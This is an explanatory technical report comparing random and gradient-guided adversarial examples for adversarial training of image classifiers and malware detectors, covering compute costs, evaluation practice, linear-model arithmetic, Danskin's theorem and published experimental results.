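# Guided and Unguided Adversarial Examples in Adversarial Training

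## Guided and unguided examples, and what a fair comparison needs

Adversarial training is a way to make a machine-learning model harder to fool. During training, the developer alters each input slightly, within fixed limits, and teaches the model to still give the correct answer. An altered input is an unguided example if the developer picks the alteration at random, and a guided example if the developer searches for an alteration that the current model handles badly. The search usually takes extra computation, so the practical question is which approach gives more robustness for the same amount of computation.

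### Classifiers, gradients and permitted changes

A classifier takes an input, such as the pixel values of a photograph, and returns a score for each possible label. The scores depend on a large set of adjustable numbers, the weights θ. The loss L(θ, x, y) measures how badly the classifier does on an input x whose correct label is y. The loss is near zero when the classifier gives y high confidence, and large when it gives another label high confidence. Ordinary training computes the derivative of the loss with respect to each weight and changes the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the loss.

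The same calculus can hold the weights fixed and give the derivative of the loss with respect to each number in the input. This input gradient, ∇ₓL, shows whether brightening or darkening each pixel would raise the loss, and how steeply. An attacker who has the weights can use it to change the input in a way that raises the loss.

An adversarial example is an input altered within permitted limits so that a model gets it wrong. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), by Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy, contains the best-known case. An image network labelled a photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence. A very slight shift to each pixel, in the direction given by the sign of the loss gradient at that pixel, made the network label the image "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence, although the two pictures look the same to a person. The perturbation set P(x) contains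 every altered version of x that the attacker may produce. For images, it is usually all pictures in which no pixel differs from the original by more than a budget ε. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes, researchers commonly set ε to 8/255, or eight of the 255 steps between a pixel's lowest and highest value.

Programs are harder to alter. Lucas, Pai and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training for Raw-Binary Malware Classifiers*, studied detectors that read an executable file as raw bytes and judge whether it is malicious. The attacker wants a malicious file to pass as benign, but the altered file must still run and do what it did before. Changing even one byte carelessly will probably break it, so P(x) contains only the files that known behaviour-preserving edits can produce. One such edit appends bytes that the program never executes.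 Another moves some instructions elsewhere and fills the gap with instructions that have no effect. For these two edits, the budget limits how much the file may grow, which was between 1% and 5% in their tests. Byte values are also categories rather than quantities, so an attacker cannot change a byte slightly along the gradient, as they could a pixel.

### A minimum over a maximum

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, stated the aim of adversarial training in a form that later work has largely kept:

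```
min over θ of   E(x,y) [  max over x′ in P(x) of  L(θ, x′, y)  ]
```

The inner maximum is the highest loss that an attacker can cause on one input with a permitted change, given the current weights. E averages this loss over the data, and training adjusts the weights to minimize that average. If the inner maximum is close to zero for an input, no permitted change makes the model misclassify it, whatever method the attacker uses.

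Developers usually can't compute the inner maximum exactly, because the loss of a deep network is a complicated function of its input, and a CIFAR-10 image contains 3,072 numbers. Instead, they use some procedure to pick one x′ from P(x) and update the weights on x′ with the correct label. The loss at x′ can't exceed the true maximum, so any such procedure can understate the threat. Guided and unguided training differ only in how they pick x′.

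Mądry and colleagues justify the substitution with Danskin's theorem. For smooth functions, the weight gradient at an inner maximiser gives a descent direction for the min-max objective. The theorem's assumptions fail in practice because networks are not smooth everywhere and the search finds only approximate maximisers. The adversarial loss nevertheless fell steadily in their training runs.

Training on random members of P(x) approximates the inner maximum poorly, but over many draws it lowers the mean loss across the perturbation set. This makes it a good way to pursue a different goal, which *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of training methods, calls probabilistic robustness, meaning the probability that a prediction stays correct under a random change. *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (2022) proposes an objective between the mean and the maximum, which gives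 extra weight to the draws with the highest losses. The mean may be a reasonable target for a developer worried only about accidental noise, but a developer who expects an attacker needs the maximum, which is the standard this report applies from here on.

### Four procedures

Most of the relevant experiments use one of the following procedures, or a close variant. Each procedure ends with the same weight update on (x′, y).

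```
One random draw
    x′ = a random member of P(x)

Worst-of-k
    draw x1, ..., xk at random from P(x)
    x′ = whichever draw has the highest loss

FGSM (fast gradient sign method)
    x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

PGD (projected gradient descent), k steps of size α
    δ = a random starting change within the budget
    repeat k times:
        δ = δ + α · sign(∇δ L(θ, x + δ, y))
        clip every entry of δ to the range −ε to ε
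    x′ = x + δ
```

*Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (Engstrom, Tran and colleagues, 2017) used worst-of-k for rotated and shifted images. With k = 1, the method is a single random draw, and as k grows, it approaches an exhaustive search. It needs the model's outputs but no derivatives.

FGSM treats the loss near x as a linear function of the pixels. If that were true, the most damaging permitted change would move every pixel by the full ε in the direction of its gradient's sign, and a single step would find it. FGSM is exact for logistic regression, which is a linear classifier, but only approximate for deep networks. PGD improves on it by taking smaller steps and recomputing the gradient after each one. It also clips the result of each step to keep it within the perturbation set, which is the "projection" in its name. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues took seven steps of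 size 2 with ε = 8, on the 0–255 pixel scale. Seven steps could cover 14 units, more than the 8 allowed, so the search has room to change direction.

Attacks differ in how much guidance they use. Worst-of-k gets one number, the loss, from each draw. A single input gradient gives a slope for each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image. Attacks that estimate the gradient from loss values alone fall between the two. Lucas and colleagues use the gradient to filter candidate edits to malware. Their guided search generates behaviour-preserving edits and keeps those that shift the file's numerical representation in a direction that agrees with the loss gradient. Their unguided version applies the same type of edits at random.

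The term "data augmentation" can blur the distinction between guided and unguided examples. It ordinarily means adding altered copies of the training data, and *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* describes adversarial training as an unusual form of it. Engstrom and colleagues list both PGD training and random rotations as data augmentation. Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml (2019), in *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness*, count both random and "smartly chosen" changes as augmentation. Lucas and colleagues reserve the term for unguided changes, so when they report that data augmentation fails to deter strong attacks, they are referring to random edits.

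### What each procedure costs

A forward pass runs an input through the network to obtain the loss, and a backward pass then computes derivatives. The simplest way to count computation is to treat the two passes as equal. An ordinary training step is then one forward-backward pair, and each gradient step in the search adds another. Training with k-step PGD therefore takes k + 1 times as much computation as ordinary training, the figure given in both *Adversarial Training for Free!* (Shafahi, Xu and colleagues, 2019) and the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023). FGSM is the case k = 1, so an epoch (one pass through the training data) takes as much computation as two ordinary epochs, as *Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) notes.

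Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, use a finer measure of compute. They count the backward pass of an ordinary training step as about two forward passes, so the whole step counts as about three. A PGD step needs derivatives only for the image, so its backward pass counts as about one forward pass and the whole step as about two. The table gives both counts for the four procedures.

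| Procedure | Extra passes to choose x′ | Cost against an ordinary step, all passes equal | Cost on the finer count |
|---|---|---|---|
| One random draw | none | 1 | 1 |
| Worst-of-k | k forward | 1 + k/2 (6 for k = 10) | 1 + k/3 (4.3 for k = 10) |
| FGSM | 1 forward, 1 backward | 2 | 1.7 |
| k-step PGD | k forward, k backward | k + 1 (11 for k = 10) | 1 + 2k/3 (7.7 for k = 10) |

Measured times fall between the two counts. Shafahi and colleagues report 780 minutes for ordinary training on CIFAR-10 and 5,418 minutes for seven-step PGD. That is a factor of 6.9, while the simple count gives 8 and the finer one 5.7. The factor also depends on the loss. Bartoldson and colleagues get a factor of nine for ten-step training because their loss, TRADES, also compares the model's outputs on the altered and unaltered images, which takes additional passes.

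By the finer count, one gradient step takes about as much computation as drawing two random alterations and checking their losses. A comparison at equal computation should therefore set ten-step PGD against worst-of-20, or against single-draw training that runs nearly eight times as long.

This arithmetic assumes that altering the input takes almost no time. That is true for pixels but not for programs, because the software has to take the file apart, find edits that preserve its behaviour and write out a working file. After much optimisation, Lucas and colleagues still needed 63 seconds on average to make one guided example of the instruction-moving kind, with the search capped at five iterations. Network passes account for little of that time. In their tests, guided examples of the instruction-moving and byte-appending kinds took at most 12–20% longer to make than unguided ones. Saving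 time is therefore a serious reason to use random examples for images, but mostly not for programs.

### Measuring robustness

Natural accuracy is the share of unaltered inputs that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under attack, and it depends on the attack used, which therefore has to be stated. One CIFAR-10 network trained by Mądry and colleagues had a natural accuracy of 87.3% and a robust accuracy of 56.1% under FGSM and 45.8% under twenty-step PGD. A better attack might lower the figure further, so robust accuracy is an upper bound on the model's true robustness.

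Malware researchers more often report the attack success rate, the share of attacked inputs that end up misclassified. This rate and robust accuracy don't always add up to 100%. If a model classifies 80 of 100 images correctly and an attack overturns 40 of those, robust accuracy is 40%, but the success rate among the correctly classified images is 50%. Malware researchers usually measure natural performance by the true positive rate (TPR) at a 0.1% false positive rate (FPR), which is the share of malware that the detector catches when its threshold lets one benign file in a thousand trigger a false alarm.

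### Conditions of a fair comparison

A fair test draws guided and unguided examples from the same perturbation set. Using the same ε is not quite enough, because uniform noise within ±ε moves a pixel by ε/2 on average, while FGSM moves it by the full ε. Any difference in results could then be due to the size of the perturbation. Goodfellow and colleagues anticipated this and used two random controls. One added noise from the whole range, and the other moved every pixel up or down at random by exactly ε. The network and its starting point should match too. Lucas and colleagues began every run from the same pre-trained detector, so that a change in robustness could only come from the further training.

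Total computation should also be equal, which training for the same number of epochs does not ensure. Zhang and colleagues timed an epoch on CIFAR-10 at 3 seconds with one random draw per image, 30 seconds with PGD, and 61 seconds with their tail-weighted method, which samples many random changes per image. With equal epochs, PGD would therefore use ten times the computation of single-draw training, and a better result for PGD would not show whether it is more efficient.

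A fair comparison reports natural accuracy with every robustness figure. Attacks can't change the output of a classifier that labels every picture "cat", but that classifier is useless. When Mądry and colleagues trained very small networks against PGD, the networks did collapse to predicting a single class. Adversarial training often causes smaller losses of natural accuracy, which a developer who rarely faces attacks may not accept.

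The attack used for evaluation must be stronger than the one used in training. In their guidelines for such tests, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) warn that a model can overfit to its training attack and look robust only against that attack. Random testing is even weaker than reusing the training attack. If a system fails on one input in a billion, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure. A moderately strong test can also mislead. The tail-weighted model of Zhang and colleagues scored 41.8% under ten-step PGD, 33.5% under twenty steps, and 0% under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) still used AutoAttack as a benchmark.

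A gradient-based evaluation may favour models trained on gradient-guided examples, because the test resembles the training. This is a reason to vary the attacks. AutoAttack includes Square Attack, which uses no gradients. Carlini and colleagues recommend using at least one gradient-free attack and, as a further check, trying 10,000 or more random changes to each input. Both should succeed less often than a gradient-based attack. If either succeeds more often, the model's gradients are probably masked. Damaging changes still exist, but following the gradient no longer leads to them, so the robust accuracy measured with gradient-based attacks is too high.

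## Why random perturbations miss the weak directions

If each pixel moves up or down at random, about half the moves hurt the classifier and half help it, so their effects mostly cancel. A change that follows the gradient moves every pixel in its harmful direction, so thousands of tiny effects add up. A linear classifier is simple enough to calculate this difference exactly, both for an attacker looking for a failure and for a developer trying to remove it through training.

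### The arithmetic of a linear score

Take a classifier with two labels that decides by the sign of a score w·x + b. The vector w contains one weight for each of the d pixel values in the image, and b is a constant. The attacker adds a change δ, whose entries can't exceed ε in size, and wants to push the score towards the wrong label. The score changes by w·δ, the sum of wᵢδᵢ over all the pixels. Each term depends on a single pixel, so the attacker does best by moving every pixel the full ε in whichever direction is harmful:

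```
guided shift  =  ε (|w1| + |w2| + ... + |wd|)  =  ε‖w‖₁
```

This is the change that FGSM makes.

Now suppose the attacker moves each pixel by +ε or −ε at random. Each term is then +εwᵢ or −εwᵢ with equal probability, so its mean is zero and its variance is ε²wᵢ². The coin flips are independent, so the variances add:

```
random shift:   mean 0,   standard deviation  ε √(w1² + ... + wd²)  =  ε‖w‖₂
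```

For a CIFAR-10 image, d = 3,072. If all the weights have the same size, ‖w‖₁ is √d times ‖w‖₂, so the guided shift equals about 55 standard deviations of the random shift. For noise drawn uniformly between −ε and ε, the ratio is about 96.

Drawing many random changes and keeping the worst helps little. The random shift is nearly normally distributed, so the largest of k draws grows only about as fast as √(2 ln k). The table gives the average result for equal weights.

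| Search | Passes needed | Share of the guided shift |
|---|---|---|
| Worst of 2 | 2 forward | 1.0% |
| Worst of 10 | 10 forward | 2.8% |
| Worst of 20 | 20 forward | 3.4% |
| Worst of 1,000 | 1,000 forward | 5.8% |
| One gradient step | 1 forward, 1 backward | 100% |

Reaching a tenth of the guided shift takes nearly 70 million random draws on average, and reaching half of it takes more than 10¹⁶⁶. A gradient step takes about as much compute as checking two random draws, so with the same compute, the gradient step achieves the whole guided shift while random draws achieve 1% of it.

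The factor of 55 assumes equal weights. The ratio of ‖w‖₁ to ‖w‖₂ ranges from 1 to √d. If the weights follow a bell curve around zero, the ratio is about 44. If only one pixel has a nonzero weight, the ratio is 1, and choosing the sign of the change at random gives the worst change half the time. Guidance therefore matters most when a classifier combines weak evidence from many pixels.

*Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) gives an example of a classifier with a weak direction. Each image in one class contains a vertical line, and each image in the other contains a horizontal line. Every pixel is also slightly brighter in the first class, by an amount a, and darker by a in the second. A person would look at the line, but a linear classifier can get every image right by adding up the pixels. To fool it, an attacker only has to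 darken or brighten the whole image by a, which may be too little to see. Changing each pixel by a with a random sign shifts the total by only about 1/√d as much, where d is the number of pixels. Overall brightness is a weak direction of this classifier because a small, coordinated change along it has a large effect. Random changes miss it because they have almost no component along it.

The difference grows with image size. If the weight vector keeps the same length ‖w‖₂ as the number of pixels d grows, random signs have the same effect at every resolution, while the guided shift grows as √d. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) similarly proves that, for many standard deep networks before training, the ℓ1 norm of the input gradient (the sum of its entries' absolute values) grows as the square root of the input dimension. The paper also found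 that a network's average gradient norm closely tracked its vulnerability.

### Searching a random subspace

Deep networks are not linear, so the factor of √d needs a separate argument. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) give one in *Robustness of classifiers* by studying searches between random and unrestricted. In this setting, which they call semi-random noise, they pick m directions at random, let the attacker combine them freely, and ask how large a change the attacker needs. With m = 1 the attacker can only move back and forth along one random line, and with m = d the search is unrestricted.

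Let r be the Euclidean distance from the input to the nearest point with a different label, and r_S the distance to the nearest such point within the random subspace S. For a linear classifier, the theorem states that, with high probability,

```
r_S  ≈  √(d/m) · r
```

The shortest way to change the label is to move straight toward the decision boundary, the surface on which two labels have equal scores. When this direction is projected onto a random m-dimensional subspace of the d-dimensional input space, only about √(m/d) of its length remains. An attacker restricted to that subspace therefore has to move about √(d/m) times as far to reach the boundary. The approximation is tight once m reaches a few hundred, but much looser for a single random direction.

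With m = d/100, the attacker needs a change only ten times larger than the smallest possible one. Ten times an invisible change may still be invisible, so a classifier that is very weak against guided attacks is also weak against noise that Fawzi and colleagues describe as "overwhelmingly random and only mildly adversarial". This mild guidance greatly reduces the number of forward passes needed. On a CIFAR-10 image, m = d/100 means about 31 directions. For a linear score, an attacker can measure the slope along all of them with 32 forward passes, including one at the starting point, and combine the slopes into a single change that achieves a tenth of the worst possible shift. Picking the best of many random draws takes tens of millions of passes to achieve the same shift. Worst-of-k is so inefficient because it discards all the draws but one, although each gives some information about the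 slope.

For deep networks the theorem needs the decision boundary to be nearly flat. Fawzi and colleagues measure flatness by fitting balls against the boundary from either side. If R is the radius of the largest ball that fits at the most sharply bent point, the curvature κ is 1/R. The condition is

```
κ · r  ≤  (0.2 / ζ) · (m/d)
```

where ζ is close to 1 for large m. In other words, R must be at least 5d/m times the distance to the boundary, or 500 times for m = d/100. It has to be so large because the random search travels a long way sideways. After a distance of √(d/m)·r, a boundary with that radius has bent by about a tenth of r, so treating it as flat causes only a small error. When the condition holds for every nearby class, the factor stays between 0.875 and 1.45 times √(d/m), apart from constants close to 1.

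Fawzi and colleagues tested the prediction on four ordinary image networks, two small ones for handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 and two larger ones for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes. They used 1,000 images per network. With m = d/100, the attacker needed on average 10.4 to 11 times the unrestricted distance, close to the theorem's factor of 10. They reported no averages for smaller m, so these results don't directly test a single random direction. Curvature is hard to measure in the full space, so they drew two-dimensional slices of the boundaries instead. The boundaries looked flat except where three classes meet, and estimates from some of the slices satisfied the condition down to about m = d/1000. The evidence for a factor of √d against pure noise is therefore good for linear classifiers and somewhat indirect for deep networks. Their one illustration also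 fits the prediction. Purely random noise had to be plainly visible to make a network label a cauliflower "artichoke", while a combination of ten random directions was much harder to see.

The theorem measures changes by Euclidean length, but most image experiments limit the change per pixel. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (2018) shows that the √d factor also holds for noise drawn uniformly within a per-pixel limit, if the classifier is linear and its weights are random. In *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (2023), Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues tested deep networks with per-pixel limits by letting PGD change only a random subset of the pixel values. Its success depended almost entirely on ε times the share of values it could change. For example, an attacker who may change a random tenth of the values by up to 10/255 succeeds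 about as often as one who may change all of them by up to 1/255.

A linear score predicts this, since a random tenth of the weights adds up to about a tenth of ‖w‖₁. With Euclidean budgets, the share of dimensions entered as a square root, in agreement with Fawzi and colleagues. The pattern held for networks trained on MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Attack success fell markedly only when the attacker controlled less than about 10% of the dimensions. A linear model predicts all of these results, which is fairly strong evidence that ordinary networks are close to linear over the distances that matter to an attacker.

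### What a training step learns from random noise

Finding damaging inputs is only half of adversarial training, because the model also has to learn from them. A Taylor expansion shows how much each kind of example has to teach. Write gᵢ for the slope of the loss with respect to pixel i, and hᵢ for its second derivative, which measures how quickly that slope changes. For small changes,

```
average loss over random signs   ≈   L(x) + (ε²/2)(h1 + ... + hd)
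highest loss over the budget     ≈   L(x) + ε (|g1| + ... + |gd|)
```

The first line has no slope terms because a random change is as likely to move down a slope as up it. Only the curvature remains, multiplied by ε²/2. With ε = 8/255, that factor is about 0.0005, while ε itself is 0.031.

Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, worked out what the random term does in training. Regularization means adding a penalty to the loss that favours smoother or simpler functions. Bishop considered a network with output f(x), trained to minimise squared error on inputs with small, independent, zero-mean noise of variance η². The expansion gives one term with squared first derivatives and another with second derivatives. The second-derivative term multiplies the gap between the output and its target, and it averages out to this order when the network fits the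 data as well as it can. What remains is

```
error with noise   ≈   error without noise  +  (η²/2) Σ (∂f/∂xi)²
```

Training on small noise is thus equivalent to a mild penalty on squared gradients, and Bishop suggested minimising that penalty directly as a practical alternative. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, each squared gradient is also multiplied by 1/(f(1−f)). The result requires small noise, plenty of data and a flexible model, so it doesn't show what large noise can achieve. Under those conditions, extra random draws estimate the same small penalty more precisely but don't make it larger.

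Training on guided examples instead penalises the gradient's dual norm, which measures the most that a change within the budget can raise the loss, to first order. The dual norm is the sum of the absolute slopes if the budget limits the change to each pixel, and the Euclidean length of the gradient if it limits the Euclidean length of the change. More generally, limiting the ℓp norm of the change penalises the ℓq norm of the gradient, where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

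### Adversarial logistic regression

For logistic regression there is no need to approximate, because the worst case has an exact formula. Let the label y be +1 or −1, and define the margin as M = y(w·x + b), which is positive when the classifier is right. The loss is log(1 + e^(−M)). As the linear calculation showed, the worst permitted change reduces the margin by ε‖w‖₁, so training on guided examples minimises

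```
log(1 + exp( ε‖w‖₁ − M ))
```

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* introduced this argument and compared the result with ℓ1 weight decay, an older method that adds a multiple of ‖w‖₁ to the loss. Weight decay keeps shrinking the weights however well the classifier does, whereas here the penalty is subtracted from the margin, so its influence fades once the margin is comfortably larger than ε‖w‖₁. In experiments on MNIST, weight decay with a coefficient of only 0.0025 on the first layer left the network with more than 5% error on its training data, and smaller coefficients gave no benefit. *Inductive Bias of Gradient Descent based Adversarial Training on Separable Data* (2019) uses the same kind of formula with an exponential loss, again subtracting a norm of the weights from the margin.

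Suppose a classifier's weights all have size 0.01 and its margin is zero on a CIFAR-10 image with pixel values between 0 and 1. With ε = 8/255, the guided change shifts the score by 0.0314 × 30.72 = 0.964. Random signs shift it by 0 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.017.

| Training example | Average shift towards the wrong label | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered image | 0 | 0.6931 |
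| One random draw | 0 | 0.6932 |
| Worst of 10 draws | 0.027 | 0.7066 |
| FGSM | 0.964 | 1.2869 |

A guided perturbation raises the loss by about 0.59, while random draws raise it by about 0.00004 on average, a ratio of nearly 16,000. A single random draw typically changes the loss by more, around 0.009, but about half of the draws lower it. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* calls zero-mean noise "very inefficient" for this reason and describes adversarial training as a way to pick out the few noisy inputs that are hard for the model. A control experiment with noise-trained networks in the same paper supports this.

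The weight updates reveal a further difference, in what the model learns to rely on. For a guided example, one step of gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to

```
s · ( y·xi  −  ε·sign(wi) )
```

where s lies between 0 and 1 and is larger when the attacked margin is worse. The first term strengthens the weight if the pixel tends to agree with the label. The second shrinks it at a fixed rate. On balance, a weight grows only if its pixel carries more than ε worth of evidence about the label, which is more than the attacker can erase.

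For a random example, the second term is noise with an average close to zero. In the numerical case, guidance pulls each weight towards zero with a strength of about 0.023. Random signs give an average pull of only about 0.0000025, and each draw adds a push of about 0.016 in a random direction, which cancels out only over many draws. With so little average pull towards zero, the weight grows whenever the pixel agrees with the label even slightly, even if an attacker could easily overwrite that pixel.

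Suppose that in the line images, the difference in brightness a is smaller than ε. Training on random noise increases the brightness weights, because brightness still predicts the label on average. This lowers the average loss but raises the worst-case loss, since an attacker can now reverse a more confident score. Guided training shrinks the same weights. A linear classifier's accuracy then collapses, because no weighted sum of pixels can tell vertical lines from horizontal ones by orientation alone. A more flexible model could learn to detect the line's orientation. Guidance can thus discourage a model from relying on fragile evidence, but the model needs enough capacity to use something better.

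### Danskin's theorem

Training on the worst input x′ treats x′ as fixed while the weights change. This might not work, because the new weights may have a different worst input. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* raises this concern about FGSM, whose sign function has a derivative of zero almost everywhere, so the weight update can't account for how the attack will change in response. The paper also reports results for differentiable attacks, which helped less.

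Danskin's theorem, a result in optimization from the 1960s, explains when the update can safely ignore the response. Let φ(θ) be the highest loss over the perturbation set when the weights are θ. Suppose that the set is closed and bounded, that the loss changes smoothly with the weights, and that exactly one input x* attains the maximum. Then

```
∇φ(θ)  =  ∇θ L(θ, x*, y)
```

The gradient of the worst-case loss φ is the ordinary weight gradient at the worst input, x*. A small change in the weights changes the loss at x* and may also move the maximum to another input nearby. The second effect is negligible for small steps, because x* already maximizes the loss over the inputs available to the attacker, so moving slightly away from it gains almost nothing. A small enough step against this gradient therefore lowers the worst-case loss, unless the gradient is zero. The gradient formula can be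 checked in adversarial logistic regression, where differentiating the exact worst-case loss gives the same update as holding the FGSM example fixed, provided no weight is exactly zero.

Training on random examples has no such guarantee. A step on a random x′ lowers the loss at that x′, but the line images show that the worst-case loss can rise at the same time.

Mądry and colleagues overextended the theorem by stating that the gradient at any maximiser gives a descent direction, even if several inputs tie for the maximum. Cevher's seminar talk *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game* gives a counterexample. Let the loss be θδ, where θ is a single weight and the attacker chooses δ between −1 and 1. The worst-case loss is |θ|, which is lowest at θ = 0. At that point every δ gives a loss of zero, so every δ is a maximiser. If the search returns δ = 1, the gradient is 1,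 and the update moves θ below zero, which raises the worst-case loss. The original proof shows that moving along the gradient raises the worst-case loss, then assumes that moving the opposite way must lower it. That inference fails where the function has a kink.

Near-ties between adversarial inputs seem to be common in deep networks. When Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around individual images, the searches ended at inputs with very similar losses. These inputs were about as far apart as random points in the perturbation set. Cevher reports the same pattern. Even if the ties aren't exact, a training step has a finite size, so repairing one bad input could make another, similarly bad one worse.

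Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training*, proposed a method based on the correct reading of the theorem. On CIFAR-10, it gained robustness faster than PGD training early in training and was more stable. PGD training still did better for networks with ReLU units and batch normalisation, two very common components, and Latorre and colleagues write that current theory can't explain why.

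Another gap is that PGD may stop at a local maximum. Mądry and colleagues answer that a local maximum is the true maximum of some smaller region around it, so the update still makes progress against an attacker confined to that region. This argument has the same uniqueness problem, and it does not cover the rest of the perturbation set. *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training* (2021) gives a convergence guarantee for approximate maximisers, under further assumptions and with a test of how close the search has come to a maximum. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) notes that the theorem does not strictly apply to an inexact search and relies on good results in practice, at least against the kind of perturbation used in training.

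Danskin's theorem therefore gives reason to expect guided training to work, but does not prove that it does. The case for training on the perturbation a search finds is stronger the closer that perturbation is to a unique maximum. A single random draw in 3,072 dimensions lands far from any such maximum, so the theorem offers much less support for unguided training.

### Where the argument weakens

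Guidance helps an attacker less when there are fewer quantities to change. With three equally important quantities, each of which can only go up or down by a fixed amount, a random draw has a one in eight chance of being the worst case, and ten draws include it 74% of the time. Rotating and shifting an image involves only three numbers, an angle and two distances, so random search can be competitive with guided search there, even though the resulting image differs from the original in thousands of pixels.

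Strong curvature also makes random noise more effective. In the Taylor expansion, the average effect of random signs matches the guided first-order effect when the slope at a typical pixel changes by twice its own size within a distance of ε. A loss that curves this sharply is far from linear within the budget, so a single gradient is also a poor guide. Training against one-step attacks can make a network's loss curve this way, which partly explains catastrophic overfitting.

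Ordinary networks show a milder form of the problem. On one CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues had trained without any attacks, FGSM's single gradient step did most of the damage, cutting accuracy from 92.7% to 27.5%. Seven-step PGD, which recomputes the gradient at each step, cut it to 1.2%. As the allowed perturbation grew, the most damaging changes aligned less and less with the gradient at the original image, and some pointed partly against it.

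Even an accurate gradient can also lead to the wrong change, because, as Cevher points out, raising the cross-entropy loss is not the same as causing an error. Suppose one permitted change gives the correct label a probability of 40% and two wrong labels 30% each, while another gives the correct label 45% and a single wrong label 55%. The first has the higher loss, 0.92 against 0.80, but only the second makes the classifier wrong. Cevher instead searches for the largest lead that any wrong label can gain over the correct one, using gradients of that lead rather than of the cross-entropy loss.

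Some networks are designed to have unreliable gradients. In *Protecting Neural Networks with Hierarchical Random Switching*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019) built a network that chooses at random among parallel parts each time it runs, so the input gradient varies between runs. PGD failed on 29% of inputs to their ordinary network and on 70% of inputs to the version with the most variable gradients. Some of that difference may come from real robustness, because a change has to fool many versions of the network at once, and some from noise in the attacker's gradient measurements. An attacker can reduce the noise by averaging the gradient over several runs, but each run requires another forward and backward pass, which offsets some of the computation saved by using guidance.

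## Pixel perturbations in image classifiers

Training on random pixel noise should give a network almost no protection against an attacker who follows the gradient, according to the arithmetic of the linear score. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* reports an early direct test of this prediction on the handwritten digits of MNIST, which are 28-by-28-pixel images with pixel values between 0 and 1. The budget was ε = 0.25. People can still read digits altered this much because nearly every pixel is either ink or blank paper.

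### The noise control of 2014

Goodfellow and colleagues used maxout networks, in which each unit outputs the largest of several weighted sums. They trained one on an equal mix of original images and FGSM examples, recomputing the examples as the weights changed. They trained two control networks with random noise instead, one using random changes of +ε or −ε and the other using uniform noise.

| Training | Error on FGSM examples | Average confidence when wrong |
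|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Random ±ε on every pixel | 86.2% | 97.3% |
| Uniform noise up to ε | 90.4% | 97.8% |
| FGSM examples | 17.9% | 81.4% |

FGSM training removed four fifths of the errors. Training with full-size (±ε) noise lowered the error rate by about three percentage points, and training with uniform noise left it one point higher, which may only be variation between runs. These results fit the linear calculation, in which, with 784 equally weighted pixels, the guided perturbation shifts the output by 28 times the standard deviation of the shift from ±ε noise. Noisy training images therefore almost never resemble the attack.

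The experiment tested the network with the same attack used to train it, FGSM, which takes a single gradient step. Multi-step attacks can break networks that resist FGSM. The paper reports that FGSM examples computed on the original network fooled the FGSM-trained network 19.6% of the time, slightly more often than examples computed on the trained network's own weights. An attacker who has the weights should do better than one who doesn't, so the trained network's gradients may have become less informative, which would make FGSM a weaker test.

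The training runs also differed in more than the choice of examples. An FGSM step takes twice as much computation as a noise step, and the set-up didn't compensate for this. Goodfellow and colleagues also enlarged the FGSM-trained network from 240 to 1,600 units per layer, and they don't give the size of the noise-trained networks. Size alone probably doesn't explain the result, since an ensemble of twelve ordinary networks still got 91.1% of FGSM examples wrong. Training on twice as many noisy images also seems unlikely to have closed a gap of 68 points.

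A later experiment supports that reading with a stronger attack. Shafahi, Ghiasi and colleagues (2019), in *Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing*, trained the digit network of Mądry and colleagues on images with Gaussian noise and attacked it with 40-step PGD at ε = 0.3. The best noise-trained version had a robust accuracy of 13.7%, compared with 93.2% for the same architecture after PGD training. At one noise level, training four times as long raised robust accuracy only from 5% to 11%. The gap was much smaller under a weaker attack, which used PGD examples computed on a separate, undefended network. There, the best noise-trained version scored 89% and the PGD-trained network 97%.

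### Finding failures at random

Random search rarely finds the inputs that a network gets wrong. In *Adversarial Diversity and Hard Positive Generation* (2016), Rozsa, Rudd and Boult made a million new digit images with InfiMNIST, a program that slightly distorts existing digits and adds noise. LeNet, a small network that classifies digits, misclassified only 2.2% of them, or about one in 45.

They then compared a million of these random digits with much smaller sets of guided ones as extra training data. One guided method moved along the raw gradient instead of its sign. Another, called hot/cold, pushed the image towards a chosen wrong class and away from the correct one. Its best version went 5% past the point where the label changed.

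| Extra training images | Number | Error on ordinary digits | Error on guided test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.94% | 64.2% |
| Random deformations | 1,000,000 | 0.70% | 48.4% |
| Raw gradient | 37,663 | 0.70% | 29.6% |
| Hot/cold, pushed 5% further | about 340,000 | 0.67% | 14.9% |

The raw-gradient set matched the random set on ordinary digits with less than 4% as many images, and it did much better on the guided test. Training length doesn't explain this, because both groups of networks trained for 30,000 iterations. For the guided networks, these were 10,000 iterations of ordinary training and 20,000 more with the new images. The image count leaves out the computation needed to find the guided examples, but that search ran once rather than at every step.

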